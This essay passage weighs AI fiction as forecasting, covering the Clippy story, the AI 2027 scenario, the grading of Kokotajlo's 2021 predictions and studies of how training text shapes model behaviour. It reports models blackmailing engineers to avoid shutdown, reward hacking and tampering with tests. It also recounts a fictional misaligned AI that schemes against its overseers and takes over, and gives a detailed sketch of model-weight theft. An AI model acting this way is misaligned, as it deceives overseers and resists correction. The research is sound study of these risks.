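The resemblance is weak evidence about takeoff, because the motive was already an old idea by 2022. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles collecting points instead. A well-informed author would probably have included something similar even if fast takeoffs were impossible. The parts that set the story apart, such as the overnight leap and the thousandfold saving, have no counterpart in the incident.

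Anyone who compares a story with later events can also choose which details to compare. Suppose a story has 30 notable details, and each independently has a 10% chance of resembling something in an AI incident over the next four years. The chance of at least one match is 96%, and the chance of three or more is 59%. Searching through several stories raises these chances further.

An advance prediction would have had to specify the event, the deadline and the probability. A forecaster in 2022 could have written, "There is a 10% probability that, by the end of 2026, at least 100 AI agents that a developer meant to keep apart will cooperate to break into another company's computers." That forecast would have been impressive, and it could have been wrong. Gwern set his story in "A.D. 20XX". That was reasonable for a story meant to stretch the imagination, but it meant that no year could count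 against the story.

Cotra's surprise shows how far people were from such a forecast. She studies AI risk for a living, yet she began the investigation wrong about the scale of what had happened, how the agents communicated and their goals. For example, she had assumed they were trying to steal the answers.

### An AI that reads about AI

HQU, the AI in the story, gets the name Clippy from an old web page in its training text about an evil paperclip maximiser. The description fits HQU's own circumstances, so HQU gives the idea "I am Clippy" a probability of 0.001%. That is enough to make it act slightly more like Clippy. It then treats those actions as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability rises to 0.1%. HQU is counting the same evidence twice, because the idea of Clippy caused the actions that seem to confirm it.

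One reader thought the mechanism very implausible but was still nervous enough to ask whether Gwern could keep web crawlers away from the page. Another suggested filling the internet with plausible stories about friendly AI, so that a future system would recognise itself in those instead. Researchers have since tested both ideas.

In January 2025 Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) but did not demonstrate it. Some of the models still became more likely to flatter users or tamper with tests, although further training of the kind used for commercial models removed the most extreme behaviour.

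Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

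| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect, even in situations they didn't cover, while the bad ones had a small effect that didn't carry over. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51% may reflect confusion as much as a tendency to misbehave. After the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model that had read the bad documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one that had read ordinary text. However, Tice and colleagues found lasting harm in some versions where they added the bad documents only towards the end. They trained each version once,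 and these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

Work by Tice and colleagues gives only limited support to the idea of training AI on novels about kind machines. *Machining Friction*, an essay on automated fiction, cites their work in favor of the idea and describes a company, Hyperstition, that released as training data five thousand AI-written novels in which the AI "doesn't go evil in the third act". The documents that worked in their experiments took many forms, including research papers, news articles and passages of science fiction. Longer stories, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of a story's text goes to plot and scenery, and that small models may not be able to apply a lesson from a gentle setting to a dangerous one.

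Short, targeted stories can have more effect. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about people helping each other. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and then starts giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. None of the stories included an AI. In other experiments, models picked up more from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones, so a polite character who does subtle harm may be a worse influence than an obvious monster like Clippy.

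Anthropic has tried favourable stories on its own models. When it tested AI models in invented dilemmas in 2025, some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company traced this behaviour to the science fiction in its training data. One remedy combined documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have with about 12,000 short stories showing an AI with something like good mental health, including equanimity and healthy boundaries. This cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, according to *Teaching Claude Why the buried finding*, a blog post about the research.

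That result is useful, but it doesn't prove that evil robots in fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Anthropic also used the stories together with the other documents, so we can't tell from the combined figure how much the stories contributed. Other researchers in this field mostly produce documents that are more instructional than literary. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a common approach in which researchers start from one description of the character they want, break it into separate facts or values, and generate many documents that each reinforce a few of them.

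### When a story influences what it describes

Fiction can also influence the people who build a technology. H. G. Wells, whom Minsky praised for his predictions, wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that makes such bombs possible. He later said that Wells had shown him what a chain reaction would mean. On the day OpenAI announced a talking assistant in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

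Wells's influence on Szilard may have affected when people built the bomb and how they thought about it, but uranium would have split whether or not anyone had read the novel. A language model's behaviour, by contrast, comes partly from the text it was trained on. Stories also influence the tests. Researchers wrote the blackmail dilemma as fiction, and Tice and colleagues based one of their test questions on a passage from AI 2027. When a model behaves like a fictional AI, the cause could be the nature of such systems, its training text, or the stories the test's designers had read.

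Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader gives a 20% probability to the premise that advanced AI systems, whatever text they were trained on, tend to seize control of their own scoring. If a matching incident has a 40% chance of occurring when the premise is true and a 10% chance when it is false, an incident raises that probability to 50%. Now suppose that stories about such behaviour would cause a matching incident in 30% of the cases that would otherwise have had none. The two chances become 58% and 37%, and the same incident raises the probability only to 28%. These numbers are invented, and METR's findings explain the Hugging Face attack well enough without any influence from Clippy, but nobody can assume that there was none.

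Researchers could get evidence that is somewhat more independent of the story by training a large model on text with no stories about AI, then giving it a scorer that it could cheat. If the model still attacked the scorer, it could not have learned to do so from Clippy. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the researchers would also have to remove stories about dishonest people, which would exclude most fiction.

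## "What 2026 Looks Like": a story scored against events

Unlike Gwern, Daniel Kokotajlo dated the events in his story, so they could be tested. In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a future history with a separate entry for each year from 2022 to 2026. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. OpenAI hired him about a year later. He left in 2024 and became the lead author of AI 2027. The story's last year is now nearly over, so readers can check almost the whole story.

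### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could. He then treated it as though it had happened, wrote the history of 2023 that seemed most likely to follow, and continued year by year. He pointed out that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, while real events run from past to future. With his method, nothing has to happen in 2024 just to make 2026 exciting. The method was also humbling, because several times he kept an event that seemed implausible when he couldn't think of a better one.

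Each year in such a story is conditional on the years before it:

P(whole story) = P(2022) × P(2023 given 2022) × P(2024 given 2022 and 2023) × …

If each of the five yearly entries had a 30% chance of being roughly right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five would be roughly right is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Kokotajlo understood this and expected events to diverge quickly from his account.

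The method also doesn't necessarily find the most probable story. Suppose governments will either leave AI alone next year (60%) or regulate it (40%). If they leave it alone, ten different sequels are equally likely, so each of those two-year stories has a probability of 6%. If they regulate it, one sequel has a 90% chance, so that two-year story has a probability of 36%. A writer who starts with the more likely first year ends up with a story only a sixth as probable as the most probable one. Choosing the most likely event every time also produces a story with fewer surprises than real history, because unlikely events happen constantly but no particular one is the best guess. "What 2026 Looks Like", for example, doesn't include Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

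Kokotajlo wrote the story for a workshop. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) asked participants to write plausible futures, criticise the implausible parts of each other's work, revise their own and repeat. One of his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Workshops like this supplied stories for AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), a collection of short future histories. AI Impacts wanted to test whether abstract views about AI, such as a theory of how it might cause extinction or a plan for keeping it safe, have at least one plausible concrete version. It also hoped to notice themes that recurred across stories and to widen the range of futures people consider.

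The project's writers keep revising until readers stop objecting. This catches mistakes the readers can recognise, but not false beliefs they share with the writer. Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a good objection to Kokotajlo's story when she told him he had probably exaggerated how many Americans would get their news from social media. He added a note saying so but didn't change the plot, and the part about online propaganda turned out to be his biggest miss.

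### Ten statements and their outcomes

Several people have compared the story with events. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong post, grades 35 of the story's statements about 2022 to 2024. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through every year with Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then briefly lists the main errors. Its writer, Scott Alexander, isn't a neutral judge because he co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that the technical forecasts held up and the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a further source on AI agents, comes from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded.

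| Year in the story | Statement | What happened | Source for the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hype about AI is building | Nobody has an agreed measure of hype | *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* | Too vague |
| 2023 | Revenue can repay the cost of training the biggest models within about a year | Training cost upwards of $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year | Collier | Right |
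| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10^25 calculations | Grok-2 took about 3 × 10^25 | *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* | Right |
| 2024 | The US and China are in a battle over chips, with export controls | The US restricted exports in late 2022, earlier than the story implies | Astral Codex Ten | Partly right |
| 2024 | The chip shortage starts to ease because new factories have opened | The shortage got worse and the factories were late | Collier | Wrong |
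| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits into separate political territories | No obvious surge came, and rival political groups still share platforms | Collier | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI matches human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy | Meta's Cicero played at about that level in 2022 | Collier | Partly right |
| 2025 | Developers care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer before they answer | Models that write out their reasoning, and teams of agents, became central | Nardo | Right |
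| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks | Coding agents were changing programmers' work by 2025, and wider use followed | AI Futures Project, Collier | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | More than a billion do | Collier | Right, but too low |

Some smaller details were also wrong. The story mentions "Harris' election" in 2024, apparently assuming Kamala Harris would win the presidency. A popular LessWrong post from 2025 turns out to have been written mostly by an AI, which neither Collier nor Kokotajlo remembers happening. In the story's 2026, people play video games with AI companions. Kokotajlo now thinks a little arithmetic would have led him to drop this idea, since processing a game's images is expensive and the feature would bring in little extra revenue.

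Graders can disagree even when they know what happened. The story has no "substantially bigger" models in 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* ranks this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier treats it as a miss because developers did train some bigger models. Both readings are possible because the story doesn't define "substantially". The story is also inconsistent about size, so a sympathetic grader can quote whichever figure fits best. The biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters and nothing much bigger appears in 2024, but in 2025 models "are trillions of parameters big already".

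In the story's propaganda plot, the internet is divided by 2026 among the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and Mormons are building a "Christian Coalition" system with its own email and payments. Nothing like that exists. Kokotajlo is less sure whether the story was wrong about covert persuasion, which is harder to check because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He says he was probably wrong, but that the effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he described.

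### Which hits show skill

A correct prediction is good evidence of skill only if other informed people would probably have got it wrong. As an invented example, suppose an outstanding forecaster would get an easy statement right 95% of the time and an ordinary observer 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a hit hardly distinguishes them. If they would get a surprising statement right 30% and 5% of the time, the ratio is 6. Ten easy hits, even if independent, multiply the odds that the forecaster is outstanding by only about 1.7, so counting hits can mislead.

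Several of the story's themes were already trends in 2021. Models had been growing quickly for years, the US had put tariffs on Chinese goods and restricted Huawei's access to chips, and researchers were worried about AI propaganda. The revenue forecast was much less obvious, since almost nobody was paying for language models. The claim that progress would shift from making models bigger to letting them work for longer was not obvious either. The story describes models leaving notes to themselves as they reason, and it was written well before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length.

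*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* tries to account for this by rating each statement's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it). Its yearly counts add up to 19 statements right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. All seven wrong statements were rated at least 3, so the easy statements raise the overall success rate. The fully right share falls from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as expected when each year builds on guesses about the last. The grader spent only about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who published AI 2027 with Kokotajlo less than two months later.

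The 19 hits are also far from independent, because much of the story follows from the single judgment that language models would become products people wanted. If that is right, investment, popular chatbots and heavy demand for chips all become likely. Kokotajlo recalls people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI telling him at the time that the story seemed about right. Some of his apparent foresight may therefore have come from knowing what insiders already believed, though that would have been valuable to outsiders.

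He may also have benefited from the direction events took. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected fast progress looks skilful after a period like this, but a few slow years would have made many of them look foolish at once.

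Forecasts with numbers are easier to score than a story. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for Cybench, another test, was 20 percentage points too low. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) scored ten forecasts in which she had given a task either about an 80% or about a 20% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year. With enough forecasts like these, anyone can check whether the 80% ones come true about 80% of the time. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so nobody can check his confidence this way.

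He considers stories a complement to such forecasts, partly because they raise new questions. When he reached 2026, he had to decide how chatbots would respond when millions of people asked them about their feelings, a question he says nobody was asking in 2021. In his story, companies start with chatbots that deny having feelings, but users find this boring and the market rewards more interesting replies. He calls this answer partly right and partly wrong. Raising a new question is the kind of benefit Wei Dai had in mind when he distinguished fictional insight from fictional evidence, and it doesn't depend on the answer being correct.

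### The stories nobody remembers

People still discuss Kokotajlo's story because it did well. If 200 people had each written such a story, and each had a 1% chance of looking this good by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. With ten writers, the chance would be 10%. Detailed stories like this were rare in 2021, and AI Impacts had held just two small workshops by that October, so luck alone seems a poor explanation. But many more people had made other sorts of public guesses about AI, and readers choose which of them to count as forecasters after seeing how the guesses turned out.

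Kokotajlo challenged anyone who held his errors against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from 2021. That is a reasonable answer to a critic, but it can't show how often such stories succeed. To find out, we would have to score all the stories from the workshops, including the ones that went badly wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* does something similar for short predictions by listing many people's guesses and marking the failures. It includes forecasts that would otherwise probably be forgotten, such as one person's expectation that an AI would score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when a leading model's score was 37.2%.

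Kokotajlo also stopped before the most contentious part. In a later comment on the story, he said that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI took over the world and takeoff began. He had found a takeover hard and confusing to write about, and wanted to publish the earlier years first. He suspected that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had found the published years plausible without noticing where they led. The story's good record therefore covers five years of fairly steady progress, which is weak evidence about whether he can foresee a takeoff.

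### Novelists and professional futurists

Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, examined a fairer sample of science fiction writers than Marvin Minsky's list of successes. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he asked Arb to look at Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for entertaining fiction, not for accurate forecasts.

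Arb gathered 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and left out their fiction. It searched the files with software and by hand, then graded each prediction related to technology. Most had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky reports on 458 predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages in the table leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. The last column, calculated from Arb's counts, covers predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture.

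| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Share right: what technology can do | Share right: economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

All three writers did better on what technology could do than on what people would do with it, as did Kokotajlo in his story. *Futurism's Track Record*, informed by many histories of invention, gives a similar impression. Past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible, but they were often too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing social consequences. Kokotajlo differs on dates because he was, if anything, slightly too cautious about AI's abilities.

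Individual predictions give a better idea of the forecasts' quality. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it. Because these predictions contradict each other, one of them had to be right.

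Karnofsky thinks a success rate near half on non-obvious predictions is respectable, and argues that modern AI forecasts deserve more trust because people put far more work into them. He has a stake in the answer because he has long argued that AI could make this the most important century in history.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion in 2022. He took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people he already knew to be right or wrong, and he counted near misses as failures. Of those with enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. An admirer of Kurzweil had cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions to credit him with 86%. Luu graded 59 predictions from the same list and judged four correct. A futurist's score therefore depends heavily on what the grader accepts as a hit.

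Luu also criticised Karnofsky for giving too much credit. Arb had marked as correct a statement that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, which Luu thinks could never have been wrong. If all the ambiguous cases count as failures, the three novelists' combined success rate falls from 44% to 37%, still far above the futurists'. Luu also objected to an assessment of Kurzweil that Karnofsky had used, because its volunteers could skip predictions, so adding up their votes doesn't give the fraction of predictions that came true. *dan luu on futurist predictions* checks this complaint and finds Luu's description of the method basically accurate.

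Luu did find a few people with good records, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. Luu thinks they succeeded because they understood their subjects in detail, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. Kokotajlo's strength on AI and weakness on politics would fit that explanation. But Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, so his examples have the same selection problem as any famous forecast.

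### Right about what, wrong about how

The H. G. Wells novel that Leo Szilard read, *The World Set Free* (1914), describes a war fought with atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one. Wells had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on radium and understood that atoms contained far more energy than any explosive. He imagined people learning to speed up radioactive decay. His bombs contain an invented element, Carolinum, which releases half its remaining energy every 17 days. An aviator drops them by hand, and each one burns in the ground like a small volcano.

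A real atomic bomb works by a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. The explosive release takes about a millionth of a second, less than a trillionth of Carolinum's 17 days. Wells was right that people could build a weapon from the energy in atoms and that bombed cities would stay dangerous. But anyone who had used the novel to plan a defence would have prepared for fires that nobody could put out, not for a blast that flattened a city at once.

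Kokotajlo's account of AI agents has a similar fault. He expected developers to train language models on large numbers of games, with Diplomacy as the breakthrough, and then to apply the same methods to useful work. Instead, developers trained models on programming, mathematics and web research. Cicero, the Diplomacy program, arrived three years earlier than he predicted and led to very little of that work. Its success was also narrower than it looked, because its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI. Kokotajlo recalls that its makers worried people would trick it into giving up its position if they knew.

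In both cases the outcome depended less on the mechanism than the author supposed, because there was more than one way to get energy out of atoms or useful work out of language models. An author could therefore be right that something was possible while being wrong about the method. A mistake about the method usually does undermine claims about speed or defence, because they depend on the details that the author got wrong.

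### Novelists who say they don't predict

Many novelists would object to being scored. Big Issue reports that few science fiction authors consider themselves futurologists, and that Asimov denied any gift for prophecy. He liked to tell how his story "Everest", in which nobody would ever climb the mountain, appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

Iain Banks wrote a series of novels about the Culture, a galactic civilisation in which benevolent superintelligences run nearly everything. He opened a 1994 essay on the Culture by insisting that it didn't exist and was only a story, and in interviews he doubted that humans were nice enough ever to live that way. Kim Stanley Robinson also denies that science fiction is prediction, and compares it to 3D glasses. One lens shows a serious attempt to portray a possible future, the other shows a metaphor for the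 present, and readers need both to get the 3D effect.

If Robinson is right, a novelist may deliberately depict a future they don't think is the most likely one, because a less likely future makes a better metaphor. Arb was therefore wise to grade only nonfiction. But Kokotajlo said he was trying to be as realistic as he could, so it is fair to compare his dates with what happened.

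## AI 2027: a scenario backed by quantitative models

Kokotajlo's 2021 story stopped just before the point where he expected AI to take over the world. After leaving OpenAI and founding the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, he returned to that part in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which continues through superintelligence to 2030 and beyond. The team also published supporting forecasts of computing power, coding ability, takeoff speed, AI goals and security, so readers can check the scenario's numbers as well as its plot.

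The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. In early 2026 Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In January 2027 Agent-2 raises the pace to three times what it would be without AI, and Chinese spies steal the model the next month. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a superhuman coder that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This raises the pace of algorithmic progress to only four times what it would be without AI, because research requires more than coding. In September Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, raises it to 50 times.

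Agent-4 is also misaligned, and secretly plans to make its successor serve Agent-4 instead of people. Researchers find suggestive evidence of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. With a Chinese rival, DeepCent, only two months behind, a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The scenario splits into two endings at this point.

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and Agent-4 builds Agent-5. The scenario describes 400,000 copies of Agent-5 working as "a near-perfect hive mind" that outmanoeuvres any group of humans at office politics, a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' essay on the scenario, *When Decades Become Days*. The American and Chinese AIs frighten their governments into an arms race, then propose a peace treaty under which a new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 secretly serves the AIs that designed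 it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another, and shut it down. They go back to a design whose reasoning people can read, and by April 2028 they have Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. It negotiates peace with China's AI, and people later settle the solar system.

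### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors used the method from his 2021 story, writing one period at a time and asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls the result "rigorously researched science fiction" and reports that the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before Scott Alexander rewrote them as a story. Eli Lifland, a co-author and competitive forecaster, said they started from what they expected to happen and "tried to make it engaging".

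More than a hundred people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts on AI and AI governance. "AI 2027" also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a technique that armed forces use to think through possible wars. Each player takes a role, such as the American president, the head of an AI company, the Chinese leadership or the AIs. The players say what they would do in a given situation, the group works out the consequences, and play moves on to the next few months.

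An exercise like this is good for finding moves that a lone author would miss, because the person playing China has no reason to advance the author's plot. It is much weaker evidence about what real leaders would do, since the players risk nothing and most have never run a country. It provides no evidence about whether takeoff will happen if the organisers start the game with takeoff already under way.

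### Forecasting the superhuman coder

The March 2027 date for Agent-3's arrival comes from a timelines model that relies heavily on METR's measurements of AI "time horizons". METR records how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability. According to *AI 2027*, time horizons doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024 and every 4 months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

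That condition makes a large difference. The best 80% time horizon in March 2025 was about 15 minutes, and the table shows what it would be two years later under different assumptions. These figures come from a simplified calculation, not from the AI 2027 model.

| Time each doubling takes | Time horizon in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | Under 3 hours |
| 4 months | 16 hours |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | About 104 hours, or two and a half working weeks |
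| 4 months at first, then 15% less each time | About 4,600 hours, or over two working years |

Only the last assumption gets to years. AI 2027 argues for acceleration on the grounds that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. People don't seem to have a fixed limit on the length of project they can do, so a sufficiently capable AI might not have one either. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether each doubling should take 5%, 10% or 15% less time than the last.

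METR's tasks are also tidier than real engineering, so the authors added time for AI to close the remaining gaps, such as working in huge codebases or without clear feedback. They had to estimate most of these times themselves. The model produced a spread of dates, with 2027 among the most likely years. Lifland's own median was 2030 once he allowed for factors the model left out.

### From coding to superintelligence

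A second model estimates how long it takes to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. The milestones in between are a superhuman AI researcher, which does all AI research as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply, and a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at it than they are. For each step, AI 2027 first estimates how long human researchers would need if they improved only the software, and then how much the AIs available at each milestone would speed up the work.

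The central estimates for human researchers were about 4, 19 and 95 years. The speed-up started at 5 and rose to 25, 250 and finally 2,000. If the speed-up grows smoothly from *a* to *b* over a step that would take people *H* years, the step lasts

*H* / ln(*b*/*a*) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) years.

| Step | Human researchers alone | Speed-up | Length by the formula | Length in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
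| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 1 month |
| Total | 118 years | | 10.3 months | 9 months |

The story's takeoff compresses more than a century of ordinary research into less than a year, and its length depends heavily on the speed-ups. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limited the speed-up to 25 times, the same 118 years of work would take about five years. Nobody can measure how much a system that doesn't exist yet would speed up research, so the scenario's figures are judgments. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, who considers the scenario aggressive but plausible, puts the first step at "maybe 5 years" for people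 working alone. That hardly changes the total, whereas halving all the speed-ups would double the length of the takeoff.

Progress would still have limits after a large speed-up. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if human research would reach its limits in 5 to 10 years, AIs working 100 times as fast would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. They also assume that better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress and that computing power keeps growing at its normal rate. A tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress therefore makes AI as a whole improve only about five times as fast.

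Up to the end of 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and it describes this part as substantially more grounded than the rest. The dates in 2027 come from quantitative models. "AI 2027" estimates that the AIs' progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than it depicts for that year, so the same progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

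AI 2027 bases Agent-4's goals on one hypothesis, chosen to keep the story concrete, rather than on a quantitative model. It says there is no consensus on what goals such a system would have. The president's decisions, the committee's vote and the timing of the Chinese theft also rest on judgment. The scenario works out the theft itself in detail. About 25 servers each leak 4% of Agent-2, slowly enough to avoid a suspicious spike in traffic, and the whole operation takes under two hours. The arithmetic holds up and shows how spies could steal an AI model, but it gives no reason to think they would succeed in February 2027.

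### titotal's objections

In June 2025 titotal, the physicist who had investigated diamondoid bacteria, published a long critique of the timelines model, aimed mainly at its accelerating curve. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before and the first takes 4 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The time horizon then becomes infinite in July 2028, much as an AI with no physical delays redesigns itself infinitely often in 24 months. He thought AI 2027 gave too little justification for such a curve.

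He also showed that the accelerating version barely depends on how capable AI is today. Suppose coding is fully automated at a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The curve gets there in 30 months from a starting point of 15 minutes, and in 40 months from 15 nanoseconds. With a steady 4-month doubling time, the lower starting point would add 12 years. Although 15 nanoseconds is unrealistic and a model only has to work for realistic inputs, a forecast that would have been much the same for an almost useless AI depends little on what AIs can actually do.

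His other main complaint was that the central version of the accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly when he ran it backwards. Several other curves went through the same few points and led to very different dates. He also found that a graph the AI 2027 team had used to publicise the forecast showed a curve that their model hadn't produced.

Lifland accepted several of these criticisms but didn't agree that they made the forecast worthless. In July 2025 he and his coauthors added a note to *AI 2027* saying that changes to the model had pushed its median back by a year and a half, though 2027 remained a serious possibility. In December they replaced the faulty graph with one showing a real run of the model.

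They then built a successor, the AI Futures Model, which at first still relied on time horizons. By August 2026, they said that method had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. The second problem is close to titotal's main objection.

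Their preferred replacement starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up factor, since a factor of 1 means no help, and work out how quickly the remainder doubles. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI would work 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast after successive doublings. This measure is much closer to what the forecast is about. But the estimates of speed-up come largely from the engineers, and the authors later acknowledged that these may be too high.

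### How the scenario has scored

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. On quantitative measures, progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July more data had raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, personal assistants that could book trips appeared in 2025 and struggled to attract users, as the scenario had predicted.

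Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

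The verdict on time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matches the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the faulty graph. That graph was the forecast's most visible picture, but the model did not produce that curve, so judging the forecast by it would be unfair.

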